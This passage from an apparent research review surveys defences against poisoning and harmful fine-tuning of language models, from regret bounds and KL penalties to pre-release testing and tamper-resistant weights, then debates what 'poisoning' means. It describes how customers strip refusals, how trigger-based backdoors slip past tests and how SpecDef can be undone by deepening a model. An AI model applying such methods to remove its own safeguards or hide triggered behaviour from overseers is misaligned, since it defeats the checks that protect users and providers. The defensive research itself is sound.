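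A supplier who controls only the text can, at least in a small model, set 441 weights to a specific, useless pattern, and someone who reads the text might see nothing wrong. However, Thrush and colleagues could run the QR experiment only once, and they knew everything about how GPT-2 would train. The method also depended on the training details. For the number 67, it worked well with Adam, a widely used optimiser, but failed with plain stochastic gradient descent. The experiment used about 98,000 texts, and the team did not try to find the minimum needed.

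## Guarantees that remain when one party supplies everything

When a customer writes the whole fine-tuning file, the provider still controls the base model, its own data, the training procedure and a private set of test prompts, and it can withhold the result. Each of these can support some kind of guarantee, although no method is guaranteed to learn the provider's policy from the customer's file. Someone who trains downloaded weights on their own machines avoids nearly all of these controls, which leaves the provider with only the protections it built into the weights before release.

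### Doing nearly as well as the base model

Barreno and colleagues allowed one exception for data an attacker fully controls, called *online prediction with experts*. An expert is any source of predictions, such as a classifier. In each of K rounds, the attacker chooses where the next item comes from, M experts predict its label, and the defender combines their predictions into one. The defender then sees the true label and gives less weight to the experts that were wrong. *Regret* is the defender's total loss over all K rounds minus that of the single expert that did best.

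If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, standard methods keep the expected regret over K rounds with M experts below √(K ln M / 2). With two experts and 10,000 rounds, that is about 59 more mistakes than the best expert makes, or 0.6 per cent of the rounds. The bound holds however the experts arrived at their advice, so one of them could be a model trained entirely on an attacker's file.

If the two experts are the base model and the customer's tuned model, and a mistake means breaking the provider's policy, then the combined system breaks the policy at most slightly more often than the base model does, whatever the customer uploaded. This guarantee requires the provider to control every reply the system sends and to grade both models' replies in every round. Those grades are verified data, and the provider needs thousands of them. If the customer did the grading, the same method would shift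 its weight to the tuned model.

The result also depends on how the provider weights different failures, because low regret only requires matching the best single expert overall, not picking the right expert for each prompt. Suppose 2 per cent of prompts are requests the model should refuse and the rest are insurance questions. The base model gets 40 per cent of the insurance questions wrong and answers 1 per cent of the prohibited requests. The tuned model gets 5 per cent of the insurance questions wrong and answers 90 per cent of the prohibited requests. If all failures count equally, the tuned model's loss is 6.7 per 100 prompts and the base model's is 39.2, so a system with low regret may answer nine in ten prohibited requests. If a prohibited answer counts 100 times as much as a wrong one, the losses are 184.9 and 41.2, and the insurer gets little more than the base model it started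 with.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a relative guarantee of this kind that needs no grades. Its algorithm takes k models, at least s of which are assumed to be safe, and does not require knowing which ones. It draws a reply from a randomly chosen model and finds the probability that each of the k models gives to that reply. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing after R tries, it gives no answer.

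For any prompt and any set of bad replies, the chance of returning a bad reply is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. This is because, in one try, the chance of returning a particular reply is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign it. The sum of these averages over all the bad replies is at most the average chance of a bad reply among the s safest models, and making R tries multiplies the chance by at most R.

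With only a base model and one tuned model, s is 1. If the base model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 0.1 per cent of the time and R is 10, the combined system gives one at most 1 per cent of the time, whatever was in the fine-tuning file. But the bound covers every set of replies, so, like differential privacy, it also limits the ones an honest customer wants. If the base model words a claim decision the insurer's way 1 per cent of the time, the combined system can do so at most 10 per cent of the time.

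The system may also give no answer. At R = 10, this happens about 3 per cent of the time if the two models' probabilities overlap by 30 per cent, and 90 per cent of the time if they overlap by 1 per cent. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always answers, but it considers groups in which safe models outnumber unsafe ones, which excludes a base model paired with one hostile customer's model.

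### Mixing in the provider's own data

A provider can bring the customer's share of the training data below 100 per cent by adding its own examples. Adding 5 examples for every 100 in the customer's file lowers that share to about 95 per cent. This is still far above one half, but adding that many examples made a large difference in experiments.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly bad replies: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. They then repeated the training with 5 per cent of extra data from a general collection of harmless conversations. In one version they picked the extra examples at random. In another they picked examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did, and left out refusals. The table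 shows the percentage of misaligned answers, each from a single run:

| Customer's data | General questions, file alone | General questions, random 5% added | General questions, selected 5% added | File's own subject, file alone | File's own subject, selected 5% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 52.4 |
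| Security | 26.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 18.2 |

The selected data cut emergent misalignment by about 94 per cent on average, but did nothing to stop the model giving the bad advice that the file taught. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because they want customers to be able to teach a narrow task, even an odd one. A provider whose policy forbids insecure code would not count it as a success.

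As with replay, a small share is enough here because the harmless conversations don't contradict the customer's file. If the provider added refusals of a request that the file contains answers to, training would push the probability of refusal towards the share of refusals among the examples of that request. With one refusal for every 19 answers, the model would refuse the request 5 per cent of the time. To reach 95 per cent, the provider would need 19 refusals for every answer, or would have to weight its refusals to the same effect.

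In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved bounds for fine-tuning that minimises the loss on the customer's data plus λ times the loss on the provider's safety data. The bound on the extra loss on the model's original safety data has one part that shrinks as 1/λ and another that depends on how far the provider's current safety data differs from the original. The loss on the customer's task rises by at most λ times the disagreement between the customer's and the provider's replies, counted only over prompts that appear in both datasets, so this bound is zero if no prompts overlap.

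These proofs are about an idealised learner. They assume that training finds the exact minimum, that the log-probabilities of replies are bounded, and that the model is flexible enough to give the customer's replies on the customer's prompts and the provider's replies everywhere else. Nobody can confirm the first or third assumption for a real language model.

How much safety data a provider needs is therefore a matter for measurement. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, plus a varying number of randomly chosen safety examples. A separate model scored the harm in its replies from 0 to 4, and a second test measured how often adversarial prompts got an unsafe reply:

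| Safety examples added | Share of training data | Average harm score | Unsafe replies to adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | not given |
| 50 | 0.25% | 2.16 | 51% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 | 27% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 14% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 7% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 500 examples. Choosing the examples well also helped. A set of 150 refusals spread evenly over the categories of harm brought the score down to 1.19, compared with 1.48 for 150 chosen at random. The customer's file in this experiment was harmless, so the results are weak evidence about a file written to remove refusals.

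Adding more safety data makes the model start to refuse harmless requests. Pham and colleagues saw this with large amounts, and *DataRx* (2026) found the same trade-off in models fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. With one collection of safety data, safety got worse as the provider's share rose. With another, a few examples helped a lot, but adding more sometimes undid part of the gain. The provider's share alone therefore doesn't predict how safe the model will be.

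### Keeping the model close to where it started

The provider can instead limit how far training moves the model, which shrinks the set of models an attacker can reach without the provider having to judge the file. One common way is to add a penalty based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much the tuned model's probabilities differ from the base model's.

A small divergence limits how much the model's behaviour can have changed. If the average divergence over whole replies is 0.02, then by a standard inequality the probability of any kind of reply has changed by at most 10 percentage points on average. But this limit applies only to the prompts used to measure the divergence, which during training are usually the customer's own. If the customer's file contains only coding questions, the inequality gives no limit for questions about weapons.

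When Kaczér and colleagues tried a KL penalty on the same four files, it cut misaligned answers to general questions by 90 to 92 per cent. Unlike mixing, it also weakened what the file taught directly. Bad answers on the file's own subject fell from 51.6 to 25.7 per cent for code and from 22.7 to 8.7 per cent for legal advice. They also tested the penalty on honest tasks, including algebra in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication:

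| Task | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, usual symbols | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Algebra, swapped symbols (three versions) | 0–1% | 30–38% | 0–1% |
| Reading questions in Faroese | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| School mathematics, by reinforcement learning | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

The penalty completely blocked the swapped algebra but did no harm in Faroese, which the untuned model couldn't handle at all. Perhaps the penalty mainly prevents a model from reversing firmly learned behavior, such as refusing or reading a plus sign as addition. Two tasks are not much evidence for that, and it is unclear how often real customers need such a reversal. The protection is also fragile, since Kaczér and colleagues cite work showing that the misalignment returns after a little further training without the penalty. The provider would therefore have to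 control every later run too.

Chen and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any fine-tuning file the customer supplies. If training keeps the weights within a distance r of the base model, the loss on the original safety data rises by at most L × r, where L is the steepest rate at which that loss can change anywhere within that distance. L could be very large, because a network with billions of weights may have some direction in which a tiny step does great damage. Without a usable value for L, a provider can't use the theorem to choose a safe r.

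In experiments with a Llama 2 model, limiting the weights kept the safety loss low but restricted learning of the new task more than mixing did. The "safety" data was a general collection of instructions, so the experiments tested whether the model kept its general training, not whether it continued to refuse harmful requests.

Rare failures can go undetected under both kinds of limit if the provider checks only an average. Suppose a provider has 1,000 safety prompts and allows the average loss to rise by 0.1. The loss could rise by 1 on 100 of them and stay the same on the rest, which would reduce the probability of the safe reply by 63 per cent on each of those 100 prompts.

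Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of safety prompts on which the model gets worse. In their main experiments, the loss may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5 per cent of the prompts. At each step, the method computes the ordinary update and, if that would push the model towards breaking the limit too quickly, makes the smallest correction that prevents it. They tested the method on fine-tuning sets of 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, with three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, and report that it consistently beat earlier defences.

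The mathematical guarantee assumes exact gradients. Real training estimates gradients from small batches, and Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the resulting noise can break the limit. They suggest a safety margin to make this less likely. Even with exact gradients, the guarantee covers only the provider's own safety prompts, of which they used 5,000.

### Testing the model before release

A provider that cannot trust the fine-tuning file can still test the resulting model. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), the defence that protected SpamBayes from dictionary attacks, relied on such tests. Barreno and colleagues rejected a message if the change in accuracy it caused was more than three standard deviations below the median for ordinary messages, and dictionary messages were more than five below.

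The method wrongly rejected about 3 per cent of ordinary mail and made training roughly a hundred times slower. It caught 7 per cent of the messages aimed at a single future email when the attacker had guessed a tenth of that email's words, rising to 25 per cent when the attacker had guessed them all. Barreno and colleagues think it missed the rest because the test mail might contain nothing like the targeted email.

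A fine-tuning provider can test the finished model once instead of every training example, as Microsoft does with simulated conversations. The customer has no part in writing the test, so supplying all the training data gives them no control over it.

Testing the trained model gives a guarantee that holds for any training file and any learner. If the provider draws 3,000 prompts at random from those that real users send and finds no violations, it can be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate is below 0.1 per cent. A model with a higher rate would pass such a test less than 5 per cent of the time. The guarantee assumes that the grading is correct and that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts.

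The assumption about later prompts fails if the customer is hostile, because the customer chooses what to ask after release. If two tuned models differ only on inputs that contain a certain trigger, they produce the same results on any test without it, and no analysis of those results can tell them apart. Kearns and Li's adversary defeated learners in the same way, by making two different rules produce identical data. A longer test helps only if the trigger has a reasonable chance of turning up. If it appears in one test prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts will miss it 99 per cent of the time.

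Tests are much better at catching a customer who has removed all of a model's refusals, which almost any prohibited request will reveal, than at catching misbehaviour that only certain prompts trigger. They are weak against such conditional behaviour even when nobody planted it on purpose. Dubiński and colleagues' realigned models passed the standard questions but still misbehaved on prompts that looked like code.

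*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops formal bounds on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt, even when such replies are extremely rare. These include a lower bound, which can prove that the probability is at least a certain value but cannot prove that the model is safe. A bound for one prompt does not apply to other prompts.

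### Resistance built into the weights

Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the provider's data, drop the penalty and skip the test. The only defence left is to change the weights before release so that harmful training fails or takes too long. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets four conditions for such a defence: resistance, stability, generalisation and, optionally, trainability. Stability means that the defended model is about as good at harmless tasks as it was before. Generalisation means that the defence works against harmful data the defender did not have, whether from the same domain or a different one.

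The framework assumes that the attacker lacks the resources to train a comparable model from scratch. It also calls for testing each defence over a wide range of learning rates and against attackers who know how it works.

Later tests show why that advice was needed. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had specially defended. For each model and attack, they searched for the training settings that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by more than 10 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complies with harmful requests, each of the 21 models scored at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. Smaller trials with models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

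One defended model, trained with TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. However, it scored about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model, so a small gain in resistance came with a large loss of stability. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full range of attacks.

Some defences helped against a much weaker attacker, limited to 64 training steps and a harmful ratio of 2 per cent. With carefully tuned settings, the Booster defence cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, every score was 0.82 or higher. Such resistance might protect a careless user, but anyone holding the weights can train for longer. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that defence papers often report resistance to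 thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best defences lasted several hundred when independent teams tested them.

These results are empirical, and a defence that survives one set of attacks may fail against the next. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, looked for a mathematical basis. Their defence, SpecDef, relies on the fact that training must take smaller steps when the loss curves more sharply. If the loss curves a million times more sharply in one direction than in another, training with steps small enough to avoid overshooting in the sharper direction needs about 690,000 steps to halve the error in the shallower one. SpecDef makes the loss curve extremely sharply in some directions and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output, so the model behaves as before but is very hard to train.

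SpecDef provably raises the curvature while leaving the model's output the same. The link to training time is looser, because the formula for the best general method gives a sufficient number of steps, not the minimum every attacker needs. Experiments tested whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could relearn hazardous biology that researchers had removed. All ten earlier defences failed when the learning rate was varied. With SpecDef at a high enough setting, training broke the model at every learning rate tried. SpecDef itself changed the model's scores on ordinary tasks by about one point at most.

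SpecDef does well on resistance and stability, and it doesn't depend on which harmful data the attacker uses. But it gives up trainability because it slows all training, harmless or not, so the insurance firm could not fine-tune such a model either.

Rosati and colleagues then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by enlarging the model, and that the enlargement needed grows slowly as the defence gets stronger. If the defender has raised the steepness by a factor of 10,000, making the model about four times as deep reduces that factor to about 10. They show that, under standard assumptions such as bounded inputs and well-behaved activation functions, this applies to any defence that works by raising the curvature without limit. They conclude that future defences need a basis other than slowing training.

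One candidate is to keep dangerous material out of the pretraining text, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. In the same experiments, a model trained on heavily filtered text resisted longer than most of the defended models. At the highest learning rate tested, it still exceeded the team's threshold for hazardous knowledge after about 126 steps.

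## Whether "poisoning" still names anything

Researchers who work on these defences disagree about what "poisoning" means. Some say a customer who uploads fine-tuning data to remove a model's refusals is poisoning the model. Others call this harmful fine-tuning and keep "poisoning" for attackers who tamper with someone else's data. Much of the disagreement is about words, but the choice of word also affects which defences researchers try, which theorems they cite and whom they blame.

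### Definitions in current use

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the closest thing to an official definition. It defines a poisoning attack as one in which an adversary interferes with a model during training. In *data poisoning* the adversary "controls part of the training data", and in *model poisoning* the adversary controls the model's parameters.

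NIST's online glossary uses the same wording in its entry for *data poisoning*. But its entry for *training data control*, the capability a data poisoner uses, covers an attacker who controls "some or all" of the data. The two entries leave it unclear whether an attacker who controls all the data is doing something other than poisoning, or whether the drafters just had the usual case in mind.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds intent and concealment. It defines poisoning as deliberately injecting crafted malicious samples into a training set, and describes these samples as blending in with benign data and evading detection. In this account, the samples enter through data that the model's builder collects from the web, open data sets or outside vendors, so the attacker and the builder are different people.

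Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, define poisoning much more broadly, as the introduction of harmful or corrupted data during training, with or without a hostile party.

Taken together, these definitions contain five conditions, though none of them contains all five:

- The attack works through training data.
- The attacker controls only part of that data.
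- Someone hides the bad data from someone else.
- The victim is someone other than the supplier.
- The data are bad by some standard.

The condition about a victim is mostly implicit. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, describe an attack on a system's integrity as forcing it to misperform against its intended objectives, which are presumably not the attacker's. The condition about bad data is vague, because the possible tests for corruption give conflicting results on real files. Bad data can't mean false labels, since researchers also recognise *clean-label* poisoning, in which every label is correct.

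Even the requirement that poisoning involve training data has exceptions. Zhao and colleagues' chapter on language models includes misleading examples placed in a prompt and instructions hidden in web pages that a trained model reads. Neither changes the model's weights, so if "poisoning" covers them, it means little more than giving a model bad input.

### One word for all harmful training data

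Bowen and colleagues count three situations as data poisoning. In *malicious fine-tuning*, a customer sets out to remove a model's safeguards. In *imperfect curation*, nobody intends harm. Their example is a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news but collects articles that lean to one side. In *data contamination*, an outsider plants harmful material on the web, where a model developer is likely to collect it.

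They built a set of 5,000 training examples for each situation, with 0 to 2 per cent of them harmful. The malicious customer's set mixed passages from books with compliant answers to harmful requests. The news company's set mixed similar passages with hostile answers about one politician. The third set taught a model to write secure code in one year and flawed code in the next. The team trained 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that larger models generally picked up the bad behaviour more readily. The Gemma 2 family was an exception and probably showed the opposite trend.

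The best argument for using the word broadly is that a training procedure receives only examples, not the motives behind them. If larger models learn more from a few bad examples, a careless news company needs to know that as much as a provider with hostile customers does. A broad term keeps such findings together. It also means a provider doesn't have to establish what a customer intended, which it usually can't do.

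However, Bowen and colleagues removed one of the main differences between the three situations by fine-tuning already trained models in every case, including the one that represented planted web pages. Real web pages usually enter a model's pretraining data, and much more training follows. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents planted in pretraining text produced no successful attacks after the later stages of training. Bowen and colleagues also describe their evidence that larger models learn the hidden coding behaviour faster as suggestive but inconclusive.

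### A separate name for harmful fine-tuning

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* separates the two by timing and stealth. An attacker who plants a backdoor acts before the model's release and has to hide the trigger from the developer, while someone who fine-tunes a model for harmful purposes acts after release and has nothing to hide. The paper's formula for the fine-tuning attack therefore contains only a harmful data set, with no clean data to hide it in.

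This distinction works well for people who hold the weights, but less well for customers of a fine-tuning service, whom the paper also covers. If the provider inspects uploaded files, a customer may have good reason to hide a file's purpose. Timing doesn't cleanly separate the cases either, because Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service long after the model's release.

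Huang and colleagues see two similarities between harmful fine-tuning and data poisoning. In both, the attacker mixes malicious data with benign data that a defender cannot easily separate from it, and the model learns to give a certain kind of output when it recognises a certain kind of input. They also see two differences. A backdoor can serve almost any purpose, while harmful fine-tuning aims only to break safety training. A backdoor also responds to a trigger the attacker chose, while a harmfully fine-tuned model responds to harmful requests in general.

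Both differences separate harmful fine-tuning from backdoors more than from poisoning as a whole. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes had no trigger, but most people would still call it poisoning. An attack can also be both harmful fine-tuning and a backdoor, as when Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present. A more useful difference is that a hostile customer also supplies the benign data, which in poisoning usually comes from someone else.

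### Misuse in place of poisoning

A third position is to avoid the word "poisoning" when the attacker supplies the whole fine-tuning set. Most of the vocabulary for this position comes from Vassilev and colleagues, who define *fine-tuning circumvention* as fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals or other built-in safety measures, and *misuse enablement* as getting around technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. Their index of attacks on generative AI lists data poisoning under violations of availability and integrity, but not under misuse.

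*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* instead treats defending against harmful fine-tuning as a special case of *domain authorization*, which is research on restricting the areas in which people can use a model. The paper proposes extending this work to areas that are not harmful in themselves but carry high risks, such as health, law and finance. A publisher could then forbid a hospital to train a model on the hospital's own accurate medical records. If the hospital did so anyway, it would be training without permission, even though its data contained no bad examples.

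The argument for this position is that the model learned the customer's task correctly, and the complaint is only that the customer wasn't allowed to teach it that task.

But "misuse" implies that the customer has broken a rule, and someone who retrains downloaded weights under a permissive licence may not have broken any. "Modification" is more neutral in that case. Neither term is much help in describing accidents, such as the fall in refusals after Qi and colleagues trained models on Alpaca.

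### What surveys from 2026 do

Recent surveys mostly put harmful fine-tuning in its own category, but not consistently. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, treat poisoning and harmful fine-tuning as separate families with separate defences. In their formula for poisoning, the learner trains on clean data plus a few altered examples, each of which must stay close to its original. Their formula for harmful fine-tuning starts from the base model's parameters and has no clean data set and no such limit on the changes. Yet the first type of harmful fine-tuning they list is "malicious data poisoning".

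Li and colleagues say that researchers have no fully consistent definition of a fine-tuning attack. They instead sort attacks by what the model does afterwards. They call an attack backdoor insertion if the misbehaviour needs a trigger, and *safety alignment drift* if it doesn't. The second category also covers models that start refusing harmless requests. This is a practical way to organise experiments, but it groups a contractor who sabotages a developer's data with a customer who removes refusals at home if the resulting models behave alike.

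Huang and colleagues give harmful fine-tuning its own threat model in the 2026 version of their survey, but still write that hostile customers upload data "to poison the model". They also list Bowen and colleagues' paper among harmful fine-tuning attacks, while Wang and Luan cite it in their discussion of data poisoning. Terminology varies more widely in other papers from that year. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* refers to a model builder who poisons all of the data, and *TamperBench* prefers "tampering".

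### Six cases

The table applies the five conditions to six cases. "Supplier" means whoever made or chose the bad data. In the innocent customer case, the supplier is the person who corrupted the public data set, not the customer.

| Case | Through training data? | Only part of the data? | Hidden from someone? | Victim other than the supplier? | Bad by some standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone plants web pages for a developer to collect | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the developer | Yes | Yes |
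| A contractor secretly corrupts a developer's entire safety data set | Yes | No, all of that set | Yes, from the developer | Yes | Yes |
| A customer removes a model's refusals for personal use | Yes | No | Perhaps from the provider | Not from the training itself | By the provider's policy |
| The same customer then offers the model to unsuspecting users | Yes | No | Yes, from the users | Yes, the users | By the provider's policy |
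| A customer innocently uploads a public data set that someone else has corrupted | Yes | Usually | Yes, from the customer | Yes, the customer | Yes |
| A person retrains downloaded weights for personal use | Yes | No | No | Not from the training itself | By the publisher's policy, if it has one |

All six cases involve training data, and in all six someone could object to the data, so those two conditions do little to distinguish them. Whether a case counts as poisoning depends on the other three conditions.

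### The contractor and partial control

Suppose a developer hires ten contractors to write 500 safety examples each, and one of them secretly writes examples that teach the wrong response. That contractor controls a tenth of the data and is plainly poisoning it. Next time, the developer gives the whole job to the same contractor, who corrupts all 5,000 examples. If poisoning requires partial control, only the first case counts as poisoning, even though the contractor corrupted more data in the second.

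One could keep the condition by counting all the data the model ever trains on. At 200 tokens each, the contractor's examples come to a million tokens, or about one part in 15 million of the text used to pretrain Llama 3. By that count the contractor controls only part of the data, but so does every fine-tuning customer.

Partial control is therefore a poor test of poisoning. Most poisoners control only part of the training data because outsiders can rarely reach all of it. The contractor, who supplies the whole fine-tuning set, is still a poisoner because the developer relies on the examples to represent its policy and the contractor hides that they don't.

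The contractor's case also shows that an attack can be poisoning in the ordinary sense even when the fraction bounds offer no protection.

### Who is deceived

A customer who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals for personal use knows what is in the training data and gets the model they wanted. They may lie to the provider about the data's purpose, but the lie is a way past a control on access. Someone who lies to a pharmacist to get a drug and then knowingly takes it has likewise deceived the pharmacist without poisoning anyone. A person who retrains downloaded weights at home may not have to lie to anyone.

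Other people can still suffer. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* gives phishing as an example of what an attacker might do with the model. The people who receive the emails are victims of what the attacker does with the model after training. They would be no better off if the attacker had written the emails by hand.

Huang and colleagues describe a different customer, who wants to frame the provider. This customer gets the provider's servers to produce harmful answers and then uses those answers against the provider, perhaps in court. "Poisoning" fits this case much better because the training has a victim and the customer has to hide the plan. The file, though, could be identical to one that another customer uploads for personal use.

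The file also stays the same when the personal-use customer starts offering the model to other people as an ordinary assistant. The new users are deceived about the model, not about data they trained on. This resembles a case that Huang and colleagues discuss separately, in which someone publishes a model with a hidden backdoor and companies deploy it. Vassilev and colleagues' index lists model poisoning under supply-chain attacks, and both cases seem to fit there better than under data poisoning. If the customer tells users that the refusals are gone, they are not deceived.

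An innocent customer can supply the whole fine-tuning file and still be a victim of poisoning. Suppose someone slipped 100 bad examples into a public collection of 10,000, and the customer uploaded it without knowing about them. The other 9,900 come from the target the customer cares about, so the contamination fraction is 1 per cent and a robust method might help. A hostile customer could upload the same file because of the 100 bad examples, and a method that ignored them would work against that customer.

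These cases suggest keeping "poisoning" for when one party relies on training data that another has secretly made harmful to it. That covers the planted web pages, the contractor and the corrupted public data set. It leaves out the customer and the home user who retrain a model for themselves. It also leaves out Bowen and colleagues' careless news company, whose case is better called "contamination".

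A drawback of this definition is that nobody can tell whether a file is poisoned just by reading it, because reliance and secrecy are facts about people. Khaddaj and colleagues' pictures of cats in hats are an example.

### What depends on the name

People who think of a problem as poisoning tend to look for bad examples among good ones. Many of the defences that Wang and Luan list under poisoning work this way, for instance by giving less weight to examples that the model fits badly during training. Such defences may remove 10 examples that contradict the rest of a 1,000-example file, but if all 1,000 teach the model to answer requests it should refuse, discarding the 10 that fit worst leaves 990 that teach the same behaviour.

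Some defences against harmful fine-tuning rest on the same assumption. Huang and colleagues point out that methods that filter the customer's file assume it contains a few harmful examples among many harmless ones.

Bowen and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's service show how a check can protect one party and not another. OpenAI tested the tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and disabled those that had learned from the harmful answers. It also blocked the GPT-4o mini trained on slanted political answers, but allowed the GPT-4o version, which had a significant bias. In the paper's scenario, that bias harms the customer, who wanted a balanced model. A check for whether customers have removed safeguards may not reveal that a customer's own data has biased the model against their wishes.

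The word "poisoning" also makes some theorems look relevant when they aren't. Bowen and colleagues call the harmful share of each file its "poisoning rate". At a malicious noise rate of 2 per cent, Kearns and Li's bound allows an error of about 2 per cent, yet every GPT model the team trained on the harmful answers learned at least a moderate amount of harmful behaviour. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the other 98 per cent of the file was passages from books, which contain no information about when an assistant should refuse, so all the file's evidence about refusals came from the harmful answers.

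Responsibility is the most contested part. Saying that someone has poisoned a model suggests that its owner is the injured party. Huang and colleagues argue that a provider cannot deny liability for a model it hosts, since the harmful answers come from its servers. The provider also controls the safety training and deployment, and partly controls the fine-tuning. A publisher of open weights controls only the safety training before release. Huang and colleagues doubt that the publisher is clearly responsible for what a person does with a retrained copy, and ask why anyone would want to attack their own model. They add that such a person could claim that a model that never had safeguards came from the publisher's release.

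Elsewhere in the same survey, however, they give the publisher partial liability because the harmful behaviour comes from pretraining data it failed to filter. These are engineers' opinions, and no court is bound by them. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* places more blame on the publisher, arguing that a model is fundamentally unsafe if people can easily remove its safeguards, however well it behaves before they do. On that view, a person who retrains the weights has exposed a defect in the product, and calling it poisoning would wrongly treat the publisher as the victim.
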